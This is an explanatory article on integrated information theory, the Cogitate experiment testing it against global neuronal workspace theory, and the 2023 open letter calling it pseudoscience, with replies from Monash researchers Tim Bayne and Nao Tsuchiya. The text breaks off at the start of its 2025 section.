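# Monash researchers and the dispute over integrated information theory as pseudoscience

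## What is integrated information theory, and how was it tested?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, in 2004. Its central claim is that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of cause-effect structure in a physical system, and it includes mathematics for working out whether a system is conscious, to what degree, and in what way. It is among the most prominent and most disputed theories in consciousness science. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Two professors at Monash University in Melbourne objected. The philosopher Tim Bayne attacked the label although he is a critic of IIT, while the neuroscientist Nao Tsuchiya works on the theory and co-signed its defenders' formal reply in 2025. Their arguments depend on what the theory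 claims, including some of its stranger consequences, and on a large experiment whose first results came out three months before the letter.

### From experience to physics

Most neuroscientists who study consciousness start with the brain and ask which of its activities go along with experience. Tononi's group starts at the other end. They ask what is true of every possible experience, and then what a physical system would have to be like to account for that. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. It begins from the fact that experience exists at all and adds five properties, which they call axioms. Each axiom then gets a physical counterpart, a "postulate" about the substrate of consciousness (the set of physical units that supports the experience):

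- Existence: experience exists, so its substrate must have cause-effect power. Its units must both produce effects and undergo them.
- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for itself, so the substrate must have this power over itself.
- Information: an experience is the specific way it is, so the substrate in its current state must pick out one specific cause and one specific effect.
- Integration: an experience is a single whole, so the substrate must do this as a whole, in a way that does not reduce to the work of separate parts.
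- Exclusion: an experience has definite borders, so the substrate must be a definite set of units, no more and no fewer.
- Composition: an experience has internal structure, so subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap.

They illustrate the axioms with someone waking up in a bedroom with a white wall. The left side of the scene does not appear separately from the right side (integration), and the scene includes the wall in front but not the wall behind the person's head (exclusion). The axioms are supposed to be undeniable, meaning that nobody can coherently conceive of an experience without them. Space, time and the sense of self are not axioms, because people can conceive of experiences that lack them, and sometimes have such experiences through meditation or drugs.

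Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the project, say in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that exclusion is the one axiom that introspection does not make obvious, though they think it a reasonable assumption. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation, which is looser than the word "axiom" suggests and rests on further assumptions, such as that a world exists independently of experience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), could find no derivation of the formula from the postulates in the papers, and asked why its definition kept changing if the postulates fixed it. Version 4.0 partly answers this, because its basic measure of information is meant to be the only one that satisfies the first three postulates. But Barrett and colleagues say it remains to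 be proved that the whole procedure is the only one consistent with the axioms.

### φs, Φ and a two-unit example

The procedure has two main outputs with similar names. System integrated information, φs ("small phi"), measures how much a set of units acts on itself as a whole, and is used to determine which systems are conscious. Structure integrated information, Φ ("big phi"), is calculated only for those systems and measures how much consciousness each has.

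A system of two units, A and B, illustrates how φs works. Each unit is either on or off, and at every tick of a clock it takes on the state the other just had. If both are on, both will be on at the next tick with probability 1.

Now cut the link from A to B. In IIT a cut means replacing the signal with random noise, so B receives "on" or "off" with equal chances, and the probability that B comes on drops from 1 to 1/2. A still copies B as before. The loss on the effect side is

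φe = p × log₂(p / p_cut) = 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = log₂(2) = 1 bit,

where p is the probability of the next state in the intact system and p_cut is the probability of that same state after the cut. (The p in front matters only when the units are noisy.)

Suppose instead that A influences B, but B does not influence A. Cutting the link from A to B still removes 1 bit, but a system's integration is measured by the cut that removes the least. Here, a cut from B to A removes nothing because there is no influence in that direction, so φs is zero and the pair is not one system. Cuts have a direction so that the measure can distinguish one-way from two-way influence. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) explain in *System Integrated Information* that every part must both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it.

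The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) bears out this arithmetic, but its full rules give the mutually copying pair a φs of 2 rather than 1. To find the weakest cut, the theorists divide each loss by the number of connections that the cut could sever. Cutting one direction costs 1 bit for one connection. Cutting both lowers the probability of the joint next state to 1/4, which costs 2 bits for two connections. That is a tie, and in a tie the rule is to take the cut with the larger raw loss. The example also leaves out the cause side, where the same calculation measures how well the present state pins down the previous one. The theory takes the smaller of the two results. (In this symmetrical case they are equal.)

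The example also leaves out competing sets of units, which is a more important simplification. In a real network, many overlapping sets have a positive φs. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest value is conscious, and every set that overlaps with it is excluded. In one of the worked examples in the 4.0 paper, a pair of units scores 0.17, the trio containing that pair scores 0.13, and one member alone scores 0.04. Only the pair is conscious under the postulate, although the trio is integrated too. Barrett and colleagues point out the odd result that whether a system is conscious depends partly on matter outside it, since adding the right neighbours could create a larger set with a higher score.

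Φ is the total integrated information in the selected set's internal structure: the causes and effects its subsets specify and the overlaps among them. This number can grow very fast. Albantakis and colleagues compare networks of six units in the same state. A ring in which each unit copies the one before it has a Φ of 7.65, while a lattice in which units with different roles have partly overlapping connections has a Φ of 6,747. They think the posterior part of the human cortex resembles that kind of lattice, and that the cerebellum, whose modules connect only weakly with one another, does not.

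### Silent grids and identical behaviour

If the two copying units are both off, both will be off at the next tick with probability 1. Cutting the link from A to B lowers the probability that B stays off to 1/2, so the loss is again 1 bit. The calculation therefore doesn't require a unit to be firing, only that it could have been in another state and that this would have made a difference.

IIT therefore distinguishes an inactive unit, which is off but in working order, from an inactivated one, which is off and cannot turn on. In a five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, Φ was 10.79 with one unit on and somewhat higher with that unit off but still working. When they disabled the unit, it dropped out of the system and Φ fell to 3.31. The theory thus makes the unusual prediction that nearly silent cortex can support an experience if it is intact but not if it is disabled,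 even when it is equally silent in both cases.

The theory's most notorious implication is that simple circuits can be conscious. Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* that such circuits, if large enough, would have enormous Φ, so a data-decoding circuit that corrects errors would be far more conscious than any human. Tononi accepted this and went further, arguing that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates is conscious, whether its gates are on or off.

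Splitting any connected patch of gates in such a grid severs a link, so every patch contributes to the cause-effect structure. The patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in an empty visual field. Tononi concludes that an experience of blank, extended space consists of the grid's structure.

Aaronson replied that a definition has to get the clear cases right before anyone trusts it on the hard ones. If a new thermometer shows boiling water to be colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong, and Aaronson thought that a theory on which a grid of idle gates is conscious was similarly no longer about consciousness. He also questioned Tononi's use of evidence. Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the theory makes the cerebellum unconscious, as neuroscientists generally believe it to be. Aaronson asked how anyone could know that the cerebellum has no separate experience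 that it cannot report, and argued that if Tononi can rely on common opinion about the cerebellum, critics can rely on it about the grid.

This second reply seems harder to answer. Removing the cerebellum barely affects a patient's consciousness. This is good evidence about consciousness that patients can report, but it doesn't help establish whether systems that don't report, such as the grid, have experiences. So the case that the grid is conscious rests almost entirely on the axioms and how the theorists translated them.

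Barrett and colleagues grant that the Φ of an inactive grid grows without limit as gates are added, but argue that Φ alone is a poor guide to how much consciousness is there. They say the grid's experience would be of an empty space, and would never develop into anything else because the gates never change state. In their view, the grid has an experience when it is first assembled and no more while it stays idle. That last claim fits awkwardly with the 4.0 paper, where Albantakis and colleagues suggest that a system stuck in one state may be having an experience of "pure presence". The grid is conscious on both accounts, and the disagreement is over how troubling that is.

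Integrated information theory also implies that consciousness depends on a system's wiring rather than its behaviour, and later arguments rely on this. Albantakis and colleagues built three networks of three units each that all work like a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. The networks give the same outputs for the same inputs and go through matching sequences of eight internal states. But their connections differ, and so do their Φ values, which are 21.01 for one network and 3.64 for another. In the third, one unit feeds the other two but receives nothing back, so φs is zero and the theory treats the network as two smaller systems.

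Any network whose signals run strictly forward, with no loops, has a φs of zero, for the same reason as the one-way pair. But a loop-free network can in principle reproduce the input-output behaviour of any looping network with discrete states. If IIT is right, two systems could therefore behave identically forever even though only one is conscious. This is also why IIT's proponents deny that ordinary computers could have an experience like ours. So no test of behaviour could confirm the theory's predictions about a grid, a tollbooth or a computer. Any test has to begin with human brains, because people can say what they experience.

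### The Cogitate experiment

The rival theory in the main test was global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose leading proponents include the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. According to GNWT, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Much of what the visual system processes stays local and unconscious. When information does become conscious, brain activity suddenly amplifies and spreads, which the theorists call ignition. The information is then available across a network of higher sensory, parietal and, above all, prefrontal areas, which lie at the front of the brain. The two theories differ about what consciousness is and also about where in the cortex it arises, with GNWT emphasising the front and IIT a "hot zone" towards the back.

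In 2018, the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and a group of like-minded scientists began planning an adversarial collaboration, a study that supporters of rival theories design jointly, stating in advance which results would count against each theory (Zimmer, 2025, New York Times). The group called itself the Cogitate Consortium. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports the results. Tononi and Dehaene co-authored both papers, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

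The experiment had 256 participants, all doing the same task. The team scanned 120 with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but tracks it slowly, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head with fine timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls, which gave the most direct recordings. For MRI and MEG, the team used a third of the usable data to settle its methods and reported results from the rest.

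Participants watched a series of clearly visible faces, objects, letters and made-up letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forward and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two particular targets in each block, so that some categories mattered to the task and others did not. This let the researchers separate activity that goes with seeing something from activity that goes with having to do something about it. The theories committed their supporters to the following:

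| What the researchers measured | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain signals reveal what a person sees | Best at the back; prefrontal signals add nothing | Prefrontal cortex must carry the content |
| What happens while the picture stays in view | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it vanishes, with silence in between |
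| Which areas synchronise | Face and object areas with early visual cortex, throughout | Face and object areas with prefrontal cortex, briefly |

The results on the first point fit both theories fairly well, though GNWT less so. Software trained on the electrode data could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from posterior cortex and about 70% from prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% by chance. The direction a face was pointing, which participants could plainly see, could also be decoded from posterior cortex. In prefrontal cortex, the electrodes and MRI found no trace of it, and MEG found only a faint one, possibly leakage from posterior areas. Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve the decoding. IIT predicted this, but GNWT also allows it, since broadcasting a content adds nothing to it.

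GNWT's main failure came on the second point. Prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared but did not show the predicted second ignition when the picture vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes fitted the predicted pattern in the main analysis. The same method found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was capable of detecting it. IIT passed here, though on a lenient criterion. Twenty-five of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and signals from the back of the brain carried information about its category throughout. However, information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, while the face was still visible.

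IIT's main failure was on synchrony. If an experience depends on a network at the back of the brain acting as a whole, the parts of that network should stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasts. Ferrante and colleagues found only early, brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters had specified, and the brain's immediate response to the picture could explain most of it. GNWT's synchrony prediction also failed on the agreed measure, though a different, exploratory measure gave it some support, while IIT's prediction failed on both. The evidence against IIT here is somewhat weaker than the evidence against GNWT's second ignition, because only 12 electrodes happened to lie in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex for the equivalent analysis. But the failed prediction was the one most particular to IIT. Several other theories also place visual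 experience at the back of the brain, so success on the first two points does little to favour IIT over them.

None of this tested the core of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues tested proposals about where and how the brain realises each theory, and they acknowledge that theorists could revise those proposals and keep the mathematical core. The experiments did not test IIT's axioms, its exclusion rule or its implication that a grid could be conscious. Nobody has computed Φ for a brain, and the best-known evidence for IIT, from a clinical measure called the perturbational complexity index, does not involve computing it either. The consortium declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further joint test in monkeys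 and mice.

The public saw preliminary results at an event in New York on 23 June 2023, nearly two years before the Nature paper appeared on 30 April 2025. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes a 1998 bet that the findings helped settle. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, had wagered the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of fine wine that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and Koch lost. The way IIT came across at the event and in the press afterwards angered many in the field, and the open letter followed in September 2023.

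## What did the 2023 open letter charge, and what did each side fear for the field?

The New York event of June 2023 was part scientific session and part show. In *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, the science journalist Per Snaprud describes an audience of over 600 in a Manhattan theatre, a live band, and the settling of Koch's bet with Chalmers. Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University who co-led the Cogitate study, then presented the preliminary results in columns, one for each theory. Green rectangles marked results that agreed with a theory's predictions, red ones marked results that did not, and IIT had the most green.

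Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, was in the audience and felt she was watching a horse race. She objected that the team had presented new results to the public and the press before independent researchers could review them. She also thought the experiments had never seriously threatened IIT's central claims, so the theory was almost certain to do well. The coverage made her angrier, because most reports mentioned only two theories when dozens exist, and some called IIT "leading" or "well-established". Her former mentor Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist then at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, started a protest letter, which he wrote with Peters and a handful of others. Steve Fleming, who also signed it, had been blogging about the coverage. He published a second post on the subject the week the letter came out, according to SelfAwarePatterns'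 *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023).

People close to the dispute disagree about how much the event mattered. According to Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?*, Koch thinks the Cogitate results inspired the letter. Anil Seth, who directs a centre for consciousness science at the University of Sussex, sees the letter more as the product of a field in which everyone has their own theory. Lau's account is compatible with both views. He told Snaprud that the trouble had been building for a decade before it "reached a boiling point". Chalmers, who helped organise the evening, later wrote to Snaprud that the organisers had wanted public attention and succeeded "perhaps a little too well". In hindsight, he thought a quieter release might have been better.

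### The argument of the letter

The letter appeared on 15 September 2023 on PsyArXiv, a site where psychologists post papers before peer review. It is about a page long. The 124 signatories included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Bernard Baars, the last of whom originated the global workspace idea. They argued as follows:

1. The Cogitate experiments were skilful, but they tested "idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists" that have no real logical connection to IIT's core ideas.
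2. The results therefore don't show that anyone has meaningfully tested IIT, or that it is a "dominant", "well-established" or "leading" theory.
3. IIT implies that an idle grid of logic gates can be conscious, possibly more so than a human. It also implies that organoids (small pieces of tissue grown in a dish) and human fetuses at very early stages are likely to be conscious. Many researchers consider such claims untestable or unscientific.
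4. Given these "panpsychist commitments", the pseudoscience label should apply until the theory as a whole is testable. (Panpsychism is the view that consciousness exists throughout the physical world.) Tests of components that many other theories share are not enough.
5. If the public comes to see IIT as proven, this will affect the treatment of coma patients and debates about AI sentience and its regulation, stem cell research, animal and organoid testing, and abortion. Researchers therefore have a duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation".

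Near the end of the letter, the signatories conceded that their consensus was "not that IIT and its variants decidedly lack intellectual merit". This is weaker than saying that the theory has merit, but it seems inconsistent with a title that calls the theory pseudoscience.

The claim about the experiments is the strongest part of the argument, and some opponents of the letter accepted it. Seth agreed that the study had not tested the theories' core claims. In Nautilus he had proposed that theorists in future collaborations should state beforehand how central each prediction is to their theory. But the claim about the experiments applies to GNWT as well as to IIT.

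The complaint about the press is harder to assess. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who did his PhD with Tononi and has since published on IIT's failings, answered the letter line by line in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, on The Intrinsic Perspective. He checked the five news articles the signatories cited. None used "dominant" or "well-established", the two that used "leading" applied it to both theories, and all five presented the results as ambiguous. The Economist came closest to naming a winner, writing that IIT "seemed to have won on points".

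The signatories also accused IIT's proponents of making such claims over many years. Brian Odegaard, a signatory at the University of Florida, collected examples in PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*. Koch described IIT as "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness" in the New York Times in 2010, and as "the only dominant theory we have of consciousness" on NBC News in 2017. These quotations support the complaint much better than the five articles do.

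The letter's argument about testability relied on two published criticisms. One is that IIT can give conflicting answers about where a conscious system ends if the system's connections are perfectly symmetrical. Hoel replied that nothing in nature is perfectly symmetrical. The other, known as the unfolding argument, concerns networks without loops, which are unconscious according to IIT even when they behave just like conscious ones. Experimenters rely on behaviour, including what subjects report, so they could never check that claim.

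Hoel thinks this is a real problem, but one that IIT shares with its rivals. He and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner had argued that it arises whenever a theory's predictions can vary while the subject's reports stay the same, and that this is true of every current theory they knew of. Hoel thinks IIT attracts the objection because it is precise enough to apply to any system. If GNWT were equally precise, a critic could design an absurd device that met its conditions too, such as a gigantic mechanical bulletin board.

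If Hoel and Kleiner are right, this kind of untestability can't justify singling out IIT. Mudrik's defence is less effective. She told reporters that her team had "managed to falsify one of its predictions", which shows that scientists can test proposals about how the brain realises IIT. But the signatories had asked for a test of the theory as a whole, and the failed prediction about synchrony didn't provide one.

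The last step in the letter's argument, about medicine and abortion, is a reason to describe the theory's standing accurately, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is science. Hoel read the passage as implying that a theory counts as misinformation if it has awkward political consequences, and asked the signatories whether they meant that. A more charitable reading is that overselling a theory does more damage when doctors and legislators might act on it.

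### What Lau meant by pseudoscience

The letter does not clearly define "pseudoscience", its most controversial word, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* pointed out that week. Lau gave its reporter a "commonsensical definition" of the word as something without much scientific support that "masquerades" as if scientists had already established it. In a follow-up paper, which the neuroscientist Nicole Rust quoted online, he defined it more fully as a set of important claims with far-reaching implications that masquerade as already tested and established. In that paper's definition, science does not support the claims now and is unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future, perhaps even in principle.

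This differs from the letter's test, under which the label would no longer apply once IIT as a whole became testable. Lau's definition also depends on how people present the theory. If its supporters described IIT as a speculative idea that nobody yet knows how to test, it would stop being pseudoscience in his sense, even with the same axioms and the same conscious grid.

The charge has to rest mainly on how IIT is presented, because Lau doubts that the field can properly test any of its theories yet. Closer to Truth's *Critiques of Integrated Information Theory* quotes a passage from the same paper in which he calls that goal "unrealistic, given where the field is at the moment", even for his own theory. He may expect the other theories to become testable eventually and IIT never to. For now, though, IIT differs from them on his account mainly in the publicity it gets. He even called flat-earth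 theory less harmful, on the grounds that Science and the New York Times don't repeatedly present it as a leading theory.

In posts included in Rahul Venugopal's collection of reactions, Seth objected that the media coverage, however unfortunate, is irrelevant to whether IIT is science. To him, a theory looks like science if it can explain things and makes surprising predictions that can be tested, even if only with difficulty. This seems right about the theory itself. Lau's case is better understood as a charge against some of its promoters. Several of Lau's other examples fit that reading, such as the promoters' public discussions of panpsychism with religious leaders and the alternative-medicine advocate Deepak Chopra. But the letter's title applies the word "pseudoscience" to the theory.

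The signatories did not all share Lau's reasoning. Renzo Lanfranco, of the Karolinska Institute, argued that a theory is pseudoscience if it is presented as scientific but no one can test its core assumptions. He added that IIT's openness to panpsychism was not a problem, although the letter gives it as a ground for the label. Odegaard placed IIT "right on the edge" of what he would take seriously, and granted that it had motivated experiments he valued, including work on the perturbational complexity index. He guessed that the 124 signatories had 124 different motivations. While preparing a longer version of the letter in 2024, Lau and his co-authors voted to keep the word "pseudoscience".

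### Publicity, money and a weak theory

Lau worried about how the field rewards its researchers. He told Snaprud that public agencies have long spent little on consciousness research, so scientists depend on private foundations and on good relations with their wealthy backers. "It's all personal connections, all about what's in the media," he said. In his account, researchers therefore court journalists, who exaggerate, and donors then fund whatever looks successful. He thought IIT was the clearest case of bad science benefiting from this.

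Some of the facts are consistent with this. Koch is chief scientist of Tiny Blue Dot, one of the foundations Snaprud names. Another, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, started the series of adversarial collaborations that included the Cogitate study, as Quanta Magazine (2023) reported. But Snaprud gives no figures for how much of this money went to IIT, and Templeton also funded work by the letter's signatories. Odegaard was using Templeton money to test higher-order theory, a rival theory that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. Templeton also supported a project by Odegaard and Peters to interest American government agencies in consciousness research.

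That project gave Odegaard a practical reason to sign the letter. He was meeting officials from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and military research offices, and did not know what he could honestly tell them about IIT's main claims. He also worried about prospective students and about members of the public who read that a photodiode might be conscious.

Lau suspected that popular attention had pushed academics into treating IIT as a leading theory. There is some evidence that its fame exceeded its support. In 2018, *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* reported answers from 249 people, about 40% of them experts in the field, who overall rated global workspace theory the most promising. But Scientific American cites a 2022 review that found 101 empirical studies involving IIT. That makes IIT a leading theory in the sense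 that many scientists work on it, though it doesn't justify Koch's description of it as the "only dominant theory".

### The fear of another winter

Critics of the letter thought the word would do far more damage than the publicity. Chalmers, who does not endorse IIT, wrote that using it was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". In a further post, which Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reproduces, he explained that policy makers who hear that IIT is pseudoscience will infer that consciousness research is pseudoscience. (Lau, who was living in Japan, found the nuclear comparison offensive, and said that it likened Chalmers's own junior colleagues at New York University to mass murderers.)

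Hoel feared a "consciousness winter", a return to the decades of the twentieth century when scientists could lose credibility just for discussing consciousness. He had privately warned several signatories about this before they signed. He also worried that theorists would make their hypotheses "small and banal" to avoid the pseudoscience label. Seth expected some readers to see the letter as an attempt to police theories by appeal to authority, and others to use it as an excuse to dismiss IIT without thinking it through. Mudrik, who counted some signatories as close friends, said that the field had faced scepticism from the start and should answer it with rigorous research.

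Lau told Scientific American that he wanted young researchers, policy makers, journal editors and funders to know that a significant minority of scientists held this view of IIT. Chalmers and Mudrik were worried about largely the same people. Garret Merriam, commenting at Daily Nous, thought Hoel had it backwards, because if the criticism is sound, a field that won't police its own members becomes less trustworthy. But Merriam's argument doesn't address Chalmers's objection, which was to the word "pseudoscience". Researchers can criticise a theory harshly without using that word, as Aaronson did in 2014.

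### How much harm did the letter do?

The best-known evidence comes from Mudrik. A few weeks after the letter appeared, one of her doctoral students defended a dissertation in Tel Aviv. According to Mudrik, the examiner, a neurobiologist from outside the field, first asked why they were talking about consciousness at all, when "we've just heard that it's pseudoscience". Gomez-Marin (2023) similarly reports in *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* that a Spanish science journalist mentioned seeing a Nature article about how "consciousness research is pseudoscience".

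Both people drew the mistaken inference that Chalmers had predicted. But these are two anecdotes from opponents of the letter, and neither includes a lost grant, a rejected paper or a failed degree. Signatories also suffered some ill effects. Odegaard received an email warning of "personal and professional consequences", and wrote six days after the letter's release that he had lost sleep every night.

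Lau's own departure is harder to interpret. At a conference in Tokyo in June 2024, he told Mudrik that the field was "doomed", that he no longer wanted to train young researchers for it, and that he was leaving to run a brain imaging laboratory in South Korea. Mudrik called it a loss. The reason Lau gave was that publicity had come to matter more than scientific merit, a complaint he had already made before the letter. His leaving shows how strongly he held that view, but it is poor evidence that the letter drove people away. He also did not drop the subject entirely, as The Transmitter's *Hakwan Lau* lists an article by him on premature declarations about animal consciousness.

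Consciousness research also had a credibility problem well before 2023, which makes any effect of the letter hard to isolate. Respondents to the 2018 survey already thought the field less rigorous than other parts of neuroscience, and most thought that grants and jobs were harder to get. A year after the letter, *Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities* (Bradford, Shen and colleagues, including Peters and Odegaard, 2024) still described the field as facing "ongoing challenges to its perceived validity", and attributed these partly to the difficulty of studying subjective experience at all. The 2018 survey found no relation between how rigorous people thought the field was and how hard they thought it was to find funding or a job there, which casts some doubt on both camps' assumption that a reputation for weak science costs the field money.

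## How did researchers at Monash answer the charge, and do their answers hold?

Bayne and Tsuchiya answered the letter separately. Bayne defended IIT's standing as science, while Tsuchiya defended the theory itself.

Bayne's article appeared in September 2023 in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and Medical Xpress (2023) reprinted it the same month. Tsuchiya's documented part in the dispute is a reply he published with 21 others in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. In November 2023 he also co-wrote a paper against the unfolding argument, one of the two published criticisms behind the letter's claim that IIT is untestable.

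No signatory of the posted letter gave a Monash affiliation, but this doesn't mean the two men speak for the university. Both belong to its Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies, whose *2023–2024 Annual Report* lists them as members and whose *2024–2025 Annual Report* lists Bayne in the core team. Neither report includes a position on the dispute, and the centre had links to several sides of it. Mudrik gave a public lecture for the centre in the month the letter came out, and the advisory committee includes a Heleen Slagter, presumably the one who helped draft the letter.

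### Bayne on fame and fetuses

Bayne's own criticism of IIT predates the letter. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which he describes problems with building a theory on axioms. They also draw on an earlier paper in which Bayne and others argued that a creature's overall state of consciousness, such as wakeful rest or general anaesthesia, varies along several dimensions. This poses a difficulty for IIT, which measures the quantity of consciousness with one number, Φ. Barrett and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities instead, such as the average of Φ over time and how much the contents of experience are changing. Even then, they doubt that IIT could capture the sense of self or the capacity for suffering.

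The article first addresses the letter's complaint that IIT is not a "leading" theory. Bayne cites a 2018 and 2019 survey of consciousness scientists, separate from the informal internet survey that put global workspace theory first, in which almost half the respondents called IIT probably or definitely "promising". IIT was also one of four theories in a keynote debate at the field's 2022 conference, and one of four in a review that Bayne and Seth published that year. By one count, it is the third most discussed theory in the scientific literature.

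This is good evidence that IIT is prominent, but not that it is well supported, which is what a newspaper reader might take "leading" to mean. A researcher can call a theory promising and think there is hardly any evidence for it yet. The figures also don't rule out Lau's suspicion that academics took IIT seriously because of its publicity, since publicity could have raised all of the figures.

Bayne's point about fetuses is more clear-cut. The letter cited a paper he co-wrote for its claim about very early fetuses. He says the paper argues that no major theory of consciousness, including IIT, has consciousness emerging before 26 weeks of gestation.

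He doesn't discuss one complication. Barrett and colleagues say that under IIT every piece of matter belongs, at any given time, to exactly one conscious system. Nearly all of these systems are tiny and have almost no content, and theorists call them "ontological dust". An early fetus would therefore involve some kind of consciousness, as would a cup of tea. The signatories could perhaps defend their sentence on this basis, though not with the paper they cited. This kind of consciousness would also have no obvious bearing on abortion, because it is not an experience that belongs to the fetus as a whole. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling it "proto-consciousness", partly to ease worries about granting moral rights too freely.

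Bayne adds that some versions of other theories have implications as radical as IIT's. He gives no examples, though Hoel's conscious bulletin board would be one.

### Bridging principles and astrology

Bayne agrees with the letter that IIT's core tenets are very difficult to test, but he says the same of every theory of consciousness, because any test relies on "a host of bridging principles" that people will dispute.

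A bridging principle connects a theory's terms with something an experimenter can measure. In the Cogitate study, IIT's supporters had to assume that integration would show up as lasting synchrony, and GNWT's supporters had to assume that broadcasting would show up as prefrontal ignition. When the predicted synchrony and second ignition failed to appear, each camp could blame either its theory or its bridging principle.

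Bayne is right that the difference between IIT and GNWT is one of degree, but it is still important. GNWT is about a process in the brain, and neuroscientists have at least a rough idea of what observing it would involve. IIT identifies consciousness with a structure that nobody has worked out for any brain, so it relies much more on bridging principles to connect it to observation.

Bayne also claims that a theory needs only to generate testable predictions to be scientific, and that IIT has certainly done so. The first claim can't be right as it stands, because astrology, the standard example of a pseudoscience, also generates testable predictions. If an astrologer says that people born under Leo are more outgoing than people born under Pisces, anyone with a list of birthdays and a personality questionnaire can check.

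One way to repair the test is to look at how a theory's supporters respond to a failed prediction. Astrologers mostly carry on as before. IIT's leading theorists accepted the terms of the Cogitate study and co-authored the paper reporting that one of their predictions had failed. They can still revise the bridging principles, but so can the supporters of GNWT. Their conduct seems a better reason than Bayne's for rejecting the label.

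Another repair is to require that the predictions follow from the theory's central claims, which is roughly the letter's standard. IIT does worse by this standard, because its axioms don't mention the back of the brain, and the Cogitate predictions follow from them only if posterior cortex has the highest φs, which nobody has calculated. The Cogitate experiments didn't test a prediction much closer to the theory's core, that silent cortex can support an experience but disabled cortex cannot.

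Bayne also calls the charge "pernicious", an attempt to "deplatform" IIT that shows a lack of faith in science. If the theory is bankrupt, he says, the ordinary mechanisms of science will demonstrate it. But the signatories had not asked anyone to stop publishing or funding work on IIT. His appeal to the ordinary mechanisms was also unlikely to persuade Lau, who thought publicity and private money had already distorted them.

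### Tsuchiya and the unfolding argument

*When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023), which Tsuchiya co-wrote, challenges the unfolding argument, the most technical part of the case against IIT. The paper objects to ruling out whole classes of theory before anyone has tested them. The unfolding argument starts from the fact that a network without loops can behave identically to one with loops. Its proponents add that looking inside the two networks doesn't help, because researchers can't assume in advance which brain activity indicates consciousness when that is what they are trying to find out.

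Supporters of a theory that makes consciousness depend on loops must then say whether the loop-free twin is conscious. If they say it is, the theory is false. If they say it isn't, no experiment could ever show that they are right, so the theory is outside science. The argument applies to IIT and to recurrent processing theory, which also requires loops.

Usher and colleagues reply that this reasoning would rule out far too many theories. They use the philosopher Ned Block's example of Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves just like a person but finds every response in a look-up table and does none of the information processing that a person does. Many theorists are functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on the processing that produces behaviour, so they would want to say that the person and Blockhead differ. But no test of behaviour can tell the two apart, so by the same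 reasoning functionalist theories would be unscientific too. These include GNWT, since Blockhead broadcasts nothing. Only theories that equate the mind with behaviour would still count as scientific, and most philosophers and psychologists gave those up long ago.

This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the unfolding argument only against IIT. Hoel and Kleiner had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. But showing that an argument proves too much doesn't show where it goes wrong. Usher and colleagues think the mistake is treating inputs and outputs as the only admissible evidence. They want researchers to combine behaviour with brain data and with what people know of their own experience.

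That helps only if there is somewhere to begin, and they propose that scientists begin by testing and evaluating theories of consciousness on people, not on systems considerably different from us. If loops accompanied experience in human after human, this would be some reason to doubt that the loop-free twin is conscious. But the proposal creates a problem for IIT, because an idle grid of logic gates is also considerably different from us. If researchers set such systems aside for now, they won't test what IIT implies about them, and the letter's complaint that the theory as a whole is untested still stands.

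### The 2025 exchange

In March 2025 the letter's authors, writing as IIT-Concerned, expanded their case in Nature Neuroscience. They argued that nobody can compute Φ for a brain even in principle, and that the perturbational complexity index (PCI) results usually cited in IIT's favour don't test the theory.

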